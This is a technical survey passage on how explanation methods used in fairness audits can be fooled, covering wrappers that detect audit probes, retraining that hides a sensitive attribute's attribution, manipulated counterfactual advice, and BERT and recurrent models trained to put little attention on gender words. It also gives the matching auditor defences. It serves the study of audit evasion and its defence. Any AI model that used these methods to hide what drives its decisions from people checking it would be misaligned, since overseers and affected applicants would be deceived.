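The first test used wrappers trained to detect ordinary LIME probes. Ordinary LIME never ranked the sensitive attribute first against these wrappers. The new version ranked race first for 99.9% of COMPAS defendants and sex first for 61% of the German loan applicants. In Communities and Crime, which has 100 features, it ranked race first for only 7% of the communities but in the top ten for 84%. Ordinary LIME ranked race in the top ten for 9%, about what a random ranking would give.

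In *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) tested three other generators with LIME, SHAP and IME. IME is an older method that estimates Shapley values by direct sampling instead of fitting a linear model. The best generator overall was a collection of random trees. To make a record, it follows a path down a tree, setting a feature at each branch, and draws the remaining values from the real records at the end of that path.

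### When the company has the generator too

A company that knows about the defence can train its wrapper on the generator's output. When Saito and colleagues tested this, race still ranked first in the explanations for 84% of COMPAS defendants, but sex ranked first for only 29% of the German applicants. On Communities and Crime, race still ranked in the top ten 83% of the time.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja ran the same kind of test. The table shows how often the sensitive attribute ranked first when the harmless rule used one decoy. In the first two columns of results, the company had prepared only for the explainer's ordinary probes.

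| Explainer and dataset | Ordinary probes | Tree generator | Tree generator, company prepared for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, COMPAS | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| LIME, German Credit | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| LIME, Communities and Crime | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SHAP, COMPAS | 43% | 93% | 20% |
| SHAP, German Credit | 10% | 28% | 0% |
| SHAP, Communities and Crime | 18% | 24% | 0% |
| IME, COMPAS | 77% | 77% | 75% |
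| IME, German Credit | 67% | 60% | 64% |
| IME, Communities and Crime | 8% | 0% | 0% |

LIME with the tree generator held up well on two datasets, while SHAP did worse against a prepared company than it had with its ordinary probes. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suggest that this is because their version of LIME submits whole generated records, while SHAP still splices values from a generated record into the applicant's own. The mixture may be implausible even if both records are plausible.

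Almost every defence failed on the Communities and Crime dataset. Many of its features are shares of the same population that have to add up to 100%, such as the percentages of white and Asian residents. The researchers think their generators missed such constraints and that the wrapper's detector learned them.

Choosing a generator at random would not have protected SHAP from the attack. On COMPAS, the wrapper trained on the tree generator kept race from ranking as the most important feature for about three quarters of defendants or more, whichever of the five sampling schemes SHAP used.

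However, the more realistic the probes are, the more often the company's detector mistakes real people for probes. The wrapper that beat SHAP on COMPAS applied the biased rule to only 43% of real defendants. The decoy decided the outcome for the other 57%, so an explanation that ranked it first was correct for them. The 20% in the table therefore makes the defence look worse than it was. If the detector made its mistakes equally often in both racial groups, the parity gap would fall from 100 points to about 43, which an auditor could still find by counting decisions.

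The new probes can also change explanations when no wrapper is present. In that case, LIME's attributions differed considerably from before, while those from SHAP and IME stayed nearly the same. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a company is cheating just because ordinary LIME and the improved version give different results. IME is slower than the other two methods. The tree generator reduced the number of samples it needed by 28% to 51%, but made its errors slightly larger.

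### Asking about real people

Another way to avoid unrealistic probes is to query the model only with real records. *Don't Lie to Me* (Alvarez and Menzies, 2023) proposes a method called STEALTH for people who have plenty of their own records, such as a doctor with patient files, and want decisions from a company's model they can't inspect. STEALTH groups the records into clusters of similar people and gets the model's decision for one person from each cluster. It then trains a surrogate on those decisions and runs LIME on the surrogate. LIME still generates thousands of unrealistic records, but the company's model never receives them.

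Across ten datasets, the method needed 32 to 512 queries and took from about one second to 95 seconds. LIME commonly uses 5,000 queries for a single explanation. Alvarez and Menzies compared the features LIME ranked first for the surrogate with those it ranked first for other models, scoring the overlap from 0 (no shared features) to 1 (identical sets). For COMPAS with race as the sensitive attribute, the score was 0.67 against an honest model and 0 against a scaffolded one. For German Credit, the scores were 0.79 and 0. On a medical survey, however, the surrogate's top features matched the scaffolded model's exactly.

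By these scores, the wrapper usually did not influence the surrogate, but Alvarez and Menzies did not report how often race or sex returned to the top. Their surrogates were fairer than the original models in 21 of 48 comparisons and less fair in 6. They count this as an advantage, since their users can make decisions with the surrogate instead of the original. However, an auditor who relies on a fairer surrogate will underestimate the original model's discrimination.

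### Who supplies the data

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, presents keeping queries close to realistic data as the remedy for scaffolding. This requires records of real applicants, and the company usually has the best ones. If the company hands the auditor a misleading sample, the generator will learn the wrong patterns and produce probes that the wrapper can recognise. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models. That would help, but inspectors would still have to check that the data were complete and genuine.

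An auditor without good data could rule out impossible combinations of input values by hand. Carmichael and Scheirer describe a version of LIME called CLIME that allows this, but a subject expert must write the rules, and it works only with discrete data.

Even a genuine sample can leave gaps. If few women in the records have thirty years of unbroken employment, a generator will rarely produce such a record, and a filter for realism may discard the few it does produce. The auditor then learns little about how the model treats these women, although some of them may apply. A filter that keeps 99% of all real records could still drop much more than 1% of the records from a small minority.

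### Shapley values from realistic combinations

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, change the Shapley calculation itself. Instead of filling in hidden features from anyone in the background data, their version averages the model's output over people who share the features already revealed:

v(S) = average of f(X) among people whose features in S match the applicant's

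An explainer can fill in an applicant's hidden features with values from people who match the applicant on the other features. It then uses only realistic records, so a wrapper's behaviour on unrealistic ones does not affect the explanation. However, few people may match an applicant on several features at once. Frye and colleagues propose either training a generator to fill in the hidden features or training a second model to predict the first model's output from incomplete records.

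This calculation can credit a feature that the model never uses. Recall the lender whose model approves everyone with five years of unbroken employment, which 60% of the men and 40% of the women have. Take an approved woman, and suppose that sex and employment are the only features. Revealing her sex first lowers the expected output from 0.50 to 0.40, and revealing her employment then raises it to 1. In the other order, employment raises it from 0.50 to 1 and sex changes nothing. Averaging the two orders gives

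sex: ½ × (−0.10 + 0) = −0.05
employment: ½ × (0.60 + 0.50) = 0.55

The model does not use sex, so ordinary SHAP correctly gives it zero credit. If every man and no woman had unbroken employment, conditional SHAP would give sex and employment equal credit.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the auditor wants to know. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) describes ordinary Shapley values as "true to the model" and conditional ones as "true to the data". An auditor who reads −0.05 as proof that the lender's formula contains sex would wrongly accuse the lender. But an auditor looking for proxies would learn something that ordinary SHAP leaves out, and Frye and colleagues consider this a strength of their method.

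The same sharing of credit can help a company hide its use of a sensitive attribute. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) scaffolded models for COMPAS and for Communities and Crime, using decoys that were correlated with race. Conditional Shapley values ranked a decoy as the most important feature more often than race, even though the models used only race to decide real cases.

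Their alternative, ManifoldShap, starts with SHAP's usual combinations and drops those that a classifier judges unrealistic:

v(S) = Σ f(z) g(z) / Σ g(z)

Here z ranges over the combinations, and g(z) is 1 if z is realistic and 0 otherwise. If two models differ by at most δ on every realistic input, each v(S) also differs by at most δ, so each attribution differs by at most 2δ. Apart from training the classifier, the method takes little more computation than ordinary SHAP.

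Taufiq and colleagues simulated a model that used only one of two features, which had a correlation of 0.85. Conditional Shapley values ranked the unused feature first in more than 30% of cases, while ManifoldShap did so in 4% and ordinary Shapley values in none. The researchers then changed the model's output on unrealistic inputs. After this change, ordinary Shapley values ranked the unused feature first in more than half the cases, and ManifoldShap did so in about 10%.

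On the two real datasets, ManifoldShap ranked race first for most of the 500 cases and never ranked a decoy first. But the conditions were ideal for ManifoldShap, because the wrapper switched rules at exactly the boundary that ManifoldShap used to decide which inputs were realistic. A real company would draw its own boundary, and its wrapper could affect the attributions again wherever it applied the harmless rule to inputs that the auditor's classifier accepted. The auditor could reduce this risk by accepting fewer inputs, but would then test fewer changes to each feature and credit more features that the model doesn't use.

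### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

Chauhan and colleagues propose SHLIME, which multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. They hoped to combine LIME's resistance to inaccurate detectors with SHAP's more gradual decline as detectors improve. On COMPAS, SHLIME's accuracy at finding the bias stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75 and then fell gradually.

This evidence is weak because Chauhan and colleagues used one dataset and only wrappers built to fool LIME or SHAP. They acknowledge that they could not compare the three methods fairly without a wrapper aimed at SHLIME. They also did not determine how good SHLIME's explanations are when no one is trying to manipulate them.

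Multiplying the LIME and SHAP scores is also questionable, because fooling one explainer completely is enough to hide race in the combined score. Suppose a wrapper has fooled LIME into giving race 0 and the decoy 0.42, while SHAP still gives race 0.30 and the decoy 0.10. SHAP alone would expose the bias, but the products are 0 for race and 0.042 for the decoy. Chauhan and colleagues chose multiplication partly because they took SHAP values to lie between 0 and 1, but SHAP values can be negative, and two negative scores multiply to a positive one. An auditor who reads the two explanations side by side would still see SHAP's score for race and the sign of each score.

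### Looking for the wrapper

Carmichael and Scheirer look for decisions that seem out of place. Their auditor needs query access, the explainer's method for making probes, and a set of real records, preferably ones the company did not use for training. The model only has to return decisions, not probabilities.

The auditor first collects the model's decisions on most of the real records. To score any other input, the auditor finds its 15 nearest neighbours among these records and computes

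score = D(other) / [D(other) + D(same)]

D(same) is the distance to the farthest of those neighbours that received the same decision as the input, and D(other) is the distance to the farthest that received the opposite one. Low scores are suspicious. Suppose the lender's wrapper approves a probe that closely resembles several rejected women. If the farthest rejected neighbour is at distance 1 and the farthest approved one is at distance 3, the score is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. If none of the neighbours was approved, D(same) counts as infinite and the score is 0.

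Next, the auditor scores the remaining real records and a batch of probes made from them. The test statistic is the area between the two cumulative distributions of scores, which equals the average score of the real records minus that of the probes. A large difference suggests that the model behaves differently when an explainer queries it.

| Explainer and dataset | No wrapper | Wrapper, one decoy |
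|---|---|---|
| LIME, COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| LIME, German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| LIME, Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| SHAP, COMPAS | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| SHAP, German Credit | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| SHAP, Communities and Crime | 0.00 | 0.13 |

For SHAP, any threshold between about 0 and 0.12 separated the wrapped models from the others. For LIME, the threshold had to fall between 0.11 and 0.12, a range no wider than the typical variation between repeated runs. The comparison included only three models without wrappers, all of them simple rules. A more complicated model without a wrapper may give erratic outputs on the strange inputs LIME generates and be wrongly flagged.

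To repair an explanation, the auditor discards the probes with low scores and generates new ones until there are enough. Carmichael and Scheirer measured how well the repaired explanations ranked the features the model really used. Their measure was a correlation averaged over cases and divided by the number of features. For LIME on COMPAS with two decoys, the wrapper had reduced this measure from 0.31 to 0.10, and the repair restored it to 0.31. For SHAP on German Credit, the repair raised it from 0.12 to 0.27. The repair was less successful for LIME on Communities and Crime with one decoy, where race moved up to second place more often but not to first.

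The test for a wrapper requires fairly few queries. On COMPAS, its result became stable with about 1,000 probes, whereas explaining every case in the test set takes millions. The neighbour scores were almost as good with a tenth of the data. Still, a burst of similar queries could warn the company that an audit is under way, so Carmichael and Scheirer recommend limiting the query rate and alternating between probes based on different people.

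They did not test a company that uses its wrapper only occasionally, or a harmless model that usually agrees with the biased one. Such a model's decisions would conflict with those about real neighbours less often than a random decoy's do. A company may also not need a wrapper. Kumar and Kasyap (2026) report in *Crushing the Evidence* that this kind of anomaly detection misses concealment trained into the model itself.

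## Retraining a model to lower a feature's attribution

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, train such concealment into a model by adding one term to the training objective.

### A penalty on the gradient

Training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers to reduce a loss L, which measures how far its predictions are from the true outcomes. The company takes a finished model and trains it a little longer to reduce a different quantity:

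L′ = L + (α/n) × Σ |∂L/∂sᵢ|

Here sᵢ is the sensitive attribute's value in record i, and n is the number of records. The derivative ∂L/∂sᵢ measures how much the loss would change if that value changed slightly. The company sets α according to how much it cares about concealment. Dimanov and colleagues used α = 3 and 100 extra training steps. When α was too large, the model stopped using any of the features and gave everyone the same prediction.

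The penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, not the gradient of the model's output. For a yes-or-no prediction,

∂L/∂s = (p − y) × ∂z/∂s

where p is the predicted probability, y is the true outcome (0 or 1), and z is the model's score before it becomes a probability. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making the score less sensitive to sex, or by bringing p closer to y. A record with y = 1 and p = 0.95 counts only a tenth as much as one with p = 0.50 and the same ∂z/∂s.

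The researchers tested ten combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute: age, gender and race in Adult; age, race and sex in COMPAS; age and gender in the German credit data; and age and marital status in the Portuguese bank's marketing data. They trained networks with zero to nine hidden layers, running each depth ten times. They explained the networks with six methods. The table shows the average number of Adult training records in which gender ranked among the top five features, over ten runs of a network with five hidden layers.

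| Explanation method | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1,985 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × input | 4,485 | 3.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 4,511 | 5.3 |
| Guided backpropagation (another gradient method) | 2,904 | 0 |
| SHAP (a gradient-based version) | 3,821 | 0.1 |
| LIME | 4,029 | 28.6 |

After retraining, gender usually ranked last of the 14 features. Its rank also fell on records that the researchers had kept out of training. The company therefore doesn't need to know which of these six methods the auditor will use or which people the auditor will ask about.

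### What the company gives up

Dimanov and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small. The table shows the range across the sensitive attributes in each dataset, measured on test records and averaged over the ten network depths.

| Dataset | Accuracy lost, in percentage points | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2.7 to 3.1 | 10.3% to 10.7% |
| Bank marketing | 2.2 to 2.3 | 7.4% to 7.5% |
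| COMPAS | 2.7 to 3.2 | 18.4% to 19.0% |
| German Credit | 4.2 to 5.8 | 15.9% to 17.7% |

Retraining changed many more decisions than the accuracy figures suggest, because new errors and new correct decisions partly cancel out. For gender in Adult, accuracy fell by 2.7 points while 10.3% of decisions changed, so retraining must have made about 6.5% of decisions newly wrong and 3.8% newly right. Retraining therefore altered the model's decisions as well as its explanations, though some of the changes may be ordinary variation, since any extra training changes some decisions.

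Retraining did not make the models reliably fairer or less fair. Dimanov and colleagues used six fairness measures, including the parity gap, and found that unfairness rose for some attributes, fell for others and stayed about the same for the rest. In an earlier workshop version, they report that unfairness changed in a consistent direction for networks with up to five hidden layers and in mixed directions for deeper ones. They describe the shallower networks as becoming more unfair, but the scale of their chart suggests the opposite.

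### A hidden step or a proxy

A retrained model could have a low gradient for sex in two quite different ways. It might respond to sex only between the values that real records contain. Suppose the lender codes women as 0 and men as 1, and its probability of approval is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(s − 0.5)))

The probability of approval is almost 0 for women and almost 1 for men, but the slope at both values of s is only about 0.0009. The slope reaches 5 at s = 0.5, a value no applicant has. An auditor who looks at gradients would see almost no effect of sex in a model that approves men and rejects women.

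Alternatively, the model might ignore sex and rely on proxies such as marital status, in which case the low attribution would be correct.

Dimanov and colleagues think their retrained models still used the sensitive attribute directly, because they were more accurate than comparison models trained with that attribute held constant. Partial dependence plots also showed that the output could change considerably with the attribute. The accuracy comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, since Begley and colleagues' Adult model hardly changed its decisions when it stopped depending on sex, so losing direct access to sex need not reduce accuracy much. A large change in output with sex would also be hard to reconcile with the LIME result, because LIME tries other values of sex and should detect such a change. At least part of the drop in attribution probably reflects less direct use of sex.

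An auditor with query access can distinguish the two cases by swapping the entry for sex in each record. The swap will change many decisions if the model has a hidden step, and none if it relies only on proxies. Trying values between 0 and 1, if the system accepts them, would also reveal the step. To detect proxies, the auditor can shuffle marital status among applicants and see how many decisions change, or check how well the other features predict sex. Comparing approval rates reveals the disparity in both cases. The swap test needs care because a swapped record may be unrealistic (such as a "husband" listed as a woman), and a company could use scaffolding to treat such records differently.

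### The earlier version for images

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had already retrained image classifiers in this way. Their penalty acted on heatmaps, which mark the pixels that mattered most to a prediction. They could move the highlights to the edge of every picture, or make the heatmap for an elephant prediction highlight a fire truck instead. This swap worked on more than 90% of test images for one of their three networks, but almost never for another. Accuracy usually fell by one to three percentage points. They also retrained a model on the Adult data so that race and sex no longer appeared important, with essentially no loss of accuracy.

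Heo and colleagues also tested whether retraining had changed which pixels a network relied on. When they disturbed pixels in the order of importance given by the heatmaps from before retraining, the predictions of the old and new networks worsened almost identically. When they followed the new heatmaps instead, the predictions worsened less than when they disturbed pixels at random. The retrained network was evidently still relying on the old pixels, so its new heatmaps were wrong.

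This attack reduced accuracy much more when the heatmap was made by averaging gradients over several noisy copies of an image. Producing a convincing false heatmap then lowered the share of images with the right answer among the network's top five predictions by about ten percentage points.

### Why the gradient can change when the decisions don't

Heo and colleagues' results led Anders and colleagues to look for a mathematical reason why such retraining works. Suppose a lender records sex, s, and a proxy, z, which are both 1 for every man and 0 for every woman. The lender's score is simply s, so the gradient is 1 for sex and 0 for the proxy, or (1, 0). The lender now adds z − s to the score. This difference is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. But

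s + (z − s) = z

and the gradient is now (0, 1). All the importance has moved from sex to the proxy. The new gradient correctly describes the new formula, which would give a different answer for a person with s = 0 and z = 1. Since no such person applies, women receive the same scores as before.

The general theorem covers data whose records have D features but vary in only d independent directions. Training on such data fixes the model's slope in those d directions and leaves it free in the others. For any target explanation, there is a model that gives the same outputs as the original on real data and has a gradient whose mean squared error from the target is at most d/D, once both are suitably scaled. For small images with 784 pixels that vary in about 30 directions, the bound is about 0.04. A lender with 20 loosely related features has much less room to manipulate the gradient, unless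 it adds redundant features.

Anders and colleagues illustrate this with an invented bank whose model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It can then add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the model without changing anyone's score, because this term is always zero. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so gender's share of the total absolute weight falls from 90% to less than 0.1%. Gender's weight is still 0.9, so an auditor who reads the raw weights would find it, and would probably ask why two enormous weights cancel out.

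For neural networks, the researchers trained a copy of each model to match the original's outputs while producing a chosen explanation, a heatmap that looked like the number 42. They tested this on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. The heatmaps scored about 0.8 for similarity to the target, on a scale where 1 means identical. Accuracy fell by less than 0.25 percentage points for digits and clothing, and by up to 0.94 points for photographs.

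### Keeping only the directions in which data vary

Anders and colleagues' defence removes the part of the gradient that the company can choose freely. In the lender's data, sex and the proxy always rise and fall together. Projecting a gradient onto that shared direction replaces its values for sex and the proxy with their average, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become (0.5, 0.5), and the original and manipulated models have the same explanation. For the invented bank, gender remains the most important feature in the projected gradients of both models.

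With real data, the auditor has to estimate the directions. Anders and colleagues propose two methods:

- For digits and clothing, they find a picture's nearest neighbours in the training set and fit a flat surface through them, with 30 dimensions. They then keep only the part of the gradient that lies along that surface.
- For photographs, whose nearest neighbours are too different from one another, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a short code and rebuilds it. Small changes to the code show which directions produce realistic pictures. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

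The projected heatmaps of the original and manipulated models looked very similar. The researchers then retrained models specifically to fool the projected explanations. These explanations were considerably harder to manipulate than ordinary ones, even when the training put more weight on the false explanation.

The defence suits pictures better than loan applications. The auditor can't tell from an attribution of (0.5, 0.5) whether the formula contains sex or the proxy, although sex stays visible. A more serious problem arises if all of a woman's nearest neighbours in the data are women. The fitted surface then contains no variation in sex, and the projection sets the attribution for sex to zero, whatever the model does. The auditor would have to ensure that each neighbourhood includes both men and women. Projection also assumes that the company has changed the model's behaviour only away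 from real data, whereas Dimanov and colleagues' retraining changed many real decisions too.

### Easier advice for one group

Explanations are also sensitive to small changes in the applicant's record. A tiny change to an input can greatly alter a gradient explanation while barely affecting the prediction, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists as an established result. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports the same weakness in models that match images with text. A company can train a model to have this kind of weakness and then exploit it for a favoured group.

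Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, apply this idea to advice about how a rejected applicant could get approved. Auditors sometimes compare how much men and women would have to change. The usual programs look for a changed application x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model's probability of approval, d is the distance from the original application x, and λ balances the two terms. The search starts at x and moves downhill until no small step improves the result. It may stop in a nearby valley even if there is a better one elsewhere, so a slightly different starting point can lead to much cheaper advice.

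The company trains the model in two stages:

1. It chooses a small change δ and adjusts the model so that its predictions are accurate and rejected men would be approved, or nearly so, if δ were added to their records.
2. It keeps δ fixed and trains the model further. The objective combines accuracy, a low cost of advice for men whose records include δ, and a penalty on the difference between men's and women's average costs without δ.

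An auditor who runs the search on the original records finds that men and women need to make changes of about the same size. When a man asks for advice, the company secretly adds δ to his record before running the search. In the paper's example, changing a man's age by half a year is enough to give him advice that is much easier to follow.

The researchers trained neural networks on two datasets, German Credit and Communities and Crime. For Communities and Crime, the networks predicted whether a community has violent crime, and the favoured group was communities without a Black majority. The table shows average costs on this dataset for four search programs, including a standard one by Sandra Wachter and colleagues.

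| Search program | Majority-Black communities | Other communities | Other communities, with δ | Cost reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 | 20.1 times |
| Wachter, fewer changes | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 | 2.3 times |
| Prototypes | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 | 2.6 times |
| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 | 4.5 times |

In German Credit, the hidden change cut the measured cost of following the advice given to men by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2. At least one of those results contains a mistake, because it lists average costs of 10.51 and 13.98 but a difference of 0.06. The attack probably worked better on Communities and Crime because that dataset has 99 features to exploit, while the German experiment used seven.

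The manipulated models were at most 3.3 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones, and some were slightly more accurate. The hidden changes, added up over all features, ranged from 0.09 to 2.50 standard deviations, with the largest in the German data.

Slack and colleagues tried three defences on Communities and Crime:

- Adding random noise to the starting point cut the advantage under Wachter's program from 20.1 times to 1.2. The manipulated model's accuracy was also lower, at 75.3%, compared with 80.9% without the noise. This loss seems to fall on the company that manipulates its model, since the figure comes from a model trained to beat the noisy search.
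- Letting the search change fewer features made the attack less effective. The researchers removed ten at a time until 59 were left, with little effect on accuracy.
- Using a model with a quarter as many parameters greatly reduced the advantage, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

The researchers also suggest explanations guaranteed to give the smallest change that would reverse a decision, so the company could not hide a smaller one. An auditor could keep secret which search program it uses, although the researchers expect many audit methods to be public. They did not test whether a model trained to fool one program would also fool another.

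Since the company adds δ only when it advises customers, an auditor can also collect the advice that men and women actually received and compare how large the recommended changes were. Running the search again on the customers' original records should reproduce that advice. If the new search consistently recommends larger changes for men than the company did, the company has to explain the difference.

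### Retraining against newer tools

An auditor with full access to a neural network can examine its individual parts instead of its attributions. Feature visualisation is a common way to do this for image models. It starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it step by step until the image strongly activates a chosen part of the network. If the result looks like a dog, the auditor concludes that this part responds to dogs.

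Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, retrain a network so that this search ends at a picture of their choice. The company has to know roughly where the search starts. It then reshapes the network's response along the route from there to the target picture:

response = C − (γ/2) × (distance to target)²

Every uphill step now moves the search towards the target. A step of size ε multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − εγ, so the search approaches the target as long as εγ is below 1. This proof covers only the simplest version of the search, but the attack also worked on more elaborate versions. Natural pictures rarely lie on the search's path, and a second term in the training objective keeps the network's responses to them nearly unchanged.

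On small networks, the visualisation became an almost perfect copy of the target. On larger ones, it often reproduced only some of the target's details, such as a Dalmatian's eyes and fur. Bareeva and colleagues warn that auditors who rely on feature visualisation alone could accept a completely fabricated explanation. They also propose a simple method for recovering what the altered part actually responds to and report that it works.

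Auditors can avoid made-up pictures by looking at the real training images that activate a part of the network most strongly. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) presents ProxPulse, a method that changes both the made-up pictures and the selection of real images. It raises the network's response to a few target pictures and everything close to them. Applying it to one layer of an image classifier made most parts of that layer appear to respond to the same pictures, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

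ProxPulse had much less effect on circuits, the small groups of connections that contribute most to the response of one part of the network. In the circuit examined, at least half of the main components in each earlier layer stayed in place. Keeping only the most important 30% of the circuit's parameters largely restored the original visualisation.

They then wrote a second attack, CircuitBreaker, which trains the network so that its most important connections rank lower, while preserving the behaviour of the part they feed. The resulting circuits looked plausible but had little in common with the originals. Nanfack and colleagues offer no defence, but their attack worked less well when it had to disguise several circuits at once without losing accuracy. An auditor who inspects many circuits without announcing which ones would therefore be harder to fool.

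## Text models that hide their use of gender or race

Companies can also train text models to conceal discrimination. A model that reads job applicants' biographies first turns each word into a list of numbers called a vector. Attention gives every word a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the model bases its decision on the weighted sum of the vectors. Auditors can highlight each word according to its weight, and many people assume the model ignored any word that isn't highlighted.

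In 2019, De-Arteaga and colleagues studied models that predict people's occupations from online biographies, and used the models' attention to words such as "she" and "he" to confirm that they were biased. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues then trained models of the same kind to give gender words almost no attention while still using them.

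### Training attention away from gender words

The company lists the words it wants to hide, such as "he", "she", "Mr." and "Ms.", and adds a penalty to the training loss, much as Dimanov and colleagues did with the gradient:

R = −λ × log(1 − A)

A is the share of attention on the listed words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 4.6λ when those words get 99% of the attention, 0.69λ when they get half, and almost zero when they get 0.1%.

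Larger models have many attention heads, which work in parallel and assign their own weights. With H heads, the company can average the penalty:

R = −(λ/H) × Σ log(1 − Aₕ)

An auditor who inspects the heads one by one might still find a head that concentrates on gender. Pruthi and colleagues therefore also tried a version that penalises only the worst head:

R = −λ × log(1 − largest Aₕ)

Suppose one of 12 heads puts 99% of its attention on gender words and the others put none there. The averaged penalty is 0.38λ, while the second version gives 4.6λ.

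In the main test, the models had to tell surgeons from other physicians. More than 80% of the surgeons in the data were men. To encourage the models to use gender, the researchers kept only a tenth of the female surgeons and a tenth of the male physicians, so at least 97% of the remaining surgeons were men. The table shows the results, in percent, on 5,037 test biographies, with λ = 0.1 for the penalised models. BERT is a widely used text model with 12 heads in each layer.

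| Model | Accuracy without gender words | Accuracy, ordinary training | Attention on gender words, ordinary | Accuracy, with penalty | Attention on gender words, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple word vectors | 93.8 | 96.3 | 51.4 | 96.2 | 4.6 |
| Recurrent model | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.4 | 0.08 |
| BERT, average of heads | 95.0 | 97.2 | 13.9 | 97.2 | 0.01 |
| BERT, worst head | 95.0 | 97.2 | 99.7 | 97.1 | below 0.001 |

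A recurrent model trained without gender words misclassified about 156 more test biographies than one trained with them. The penalised model lost none of that accuracy, so it was almost certainly still using gender.

A second task gives stronger evidence, because a model needs pronouns to get every label right. The researchers labelled Wikipedia biographies as male or female by their pronouns alone, and without the pronouns the recurrent model was only 63.3% accurate. With the penalty, its attention on pronouns fell from 96.8% to less than a millionth of a percent, but its accuracy stayed at 100%.

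The method doesn't always work. When the models judged film reviews and the penalty covered the whole review, the recurrent model's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%, although BERT's barely fell. In recommendation letters for graduate school, the forbidden words were the student's rank and percentile. With a stronger penalty, the recurrent model scored 74.2%, about the same as a model given no ranks (74.7%), so it may have stopped using them. If so, its low attention to those words was an accurate explanation.

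### Where the information goes

A recurrent model reads a text word by word and carries information forward. By the time it assigns attention in "Ms. X practices medicine", the vector for "practices" can already contain the information that the person is a woman. To measure this, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero in the penalised model from the pronoun task. The model still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly.

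The simplest model can't pass information between words, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had kept using the pronouns by making their vectors larger. A word contributes its weight times its vector, so a weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 50 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 1. An auditor could detect this by multiplying each weight by the length of its vector, but would still miss gender information that had moved into neighbouring words.

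Pruthi and colleagues blocked BERT from passing information directly between gender words and other words, but it kept its accuracy. In other experiments, on tasks such as reversing a sequence of words, models with different random seeds learned different workarounds, so an auditor can't rely on looking for signs of one particular workaround.

The researchers also tested whether the altered highlights fool people. They showed three graduate students biographies, predictions and highlighted words from the recurrent models, with 50 examples for each way of assigning attention. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions made with ordinary attention and none of those made by the penalised model. Asked how well the highlights captured the reasons for the predictions, they rated the altered ones 2.67 out of 4, close to the 3.00 they gave the originals. The students agreed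 almost perfectly, but three people are too few to estimate how often auditors would be fooled.

### The dispute over attention

Researchers were already debating whether attention explains a model's predictions, even when no one has manipulated the model. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated poorly with gradients and with the effect of deleting single words, two measures that correlated well with each other. When they replaced trained models' attention weights with very different ones, the predictions often barely changed, so they argued that the original weights could not be the explanation.

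Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the evidence about correlations but object to the replacement weights, which Jain and Wallace chose separately for each text and which no trained model had produced. Film reviews in one dataset average 179 words, and the model needs to output only one number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention can provide a valid explanation even if it is not the only one.

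Researchers tested whether attention carries useful information by transferring the attention weights from a trained model to a simpler one that sees each word in isolation. On hospital notes about diabetes, the simpler model's F1 score was 0.753 with the trained weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to have misleading attention. The misleading weights also did worse than the originals on two sets of film reviews, but just as well on notes about anaemia. In another test, a model forced to weigh all words equally was almost as accurate on two sets of news articles as one with normal attention, so the weights could explain little there.

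Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection doesn't apply to the surgeon experiment, because the penalised model itself produces the misleading weights for every biography. Attention may be informative when nobody has tampered with it, but an auditor who didn't supervise the training can't rule out tampering.

People still use attention to explain decisions. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) highlights sentences in a legal case to explain a model's predictions of which statutes are relevant. It checks the highlights by deleting the sentences with the most attention and seeing whether the prediction changes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of language models instructed not to use a certain word, calls attention a "routing signal" and warns against treating it as a direct measure of what a model uses. The models gave the forbidden word about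 1.2% of their attention when they avoided it and 1.1% when they used it.

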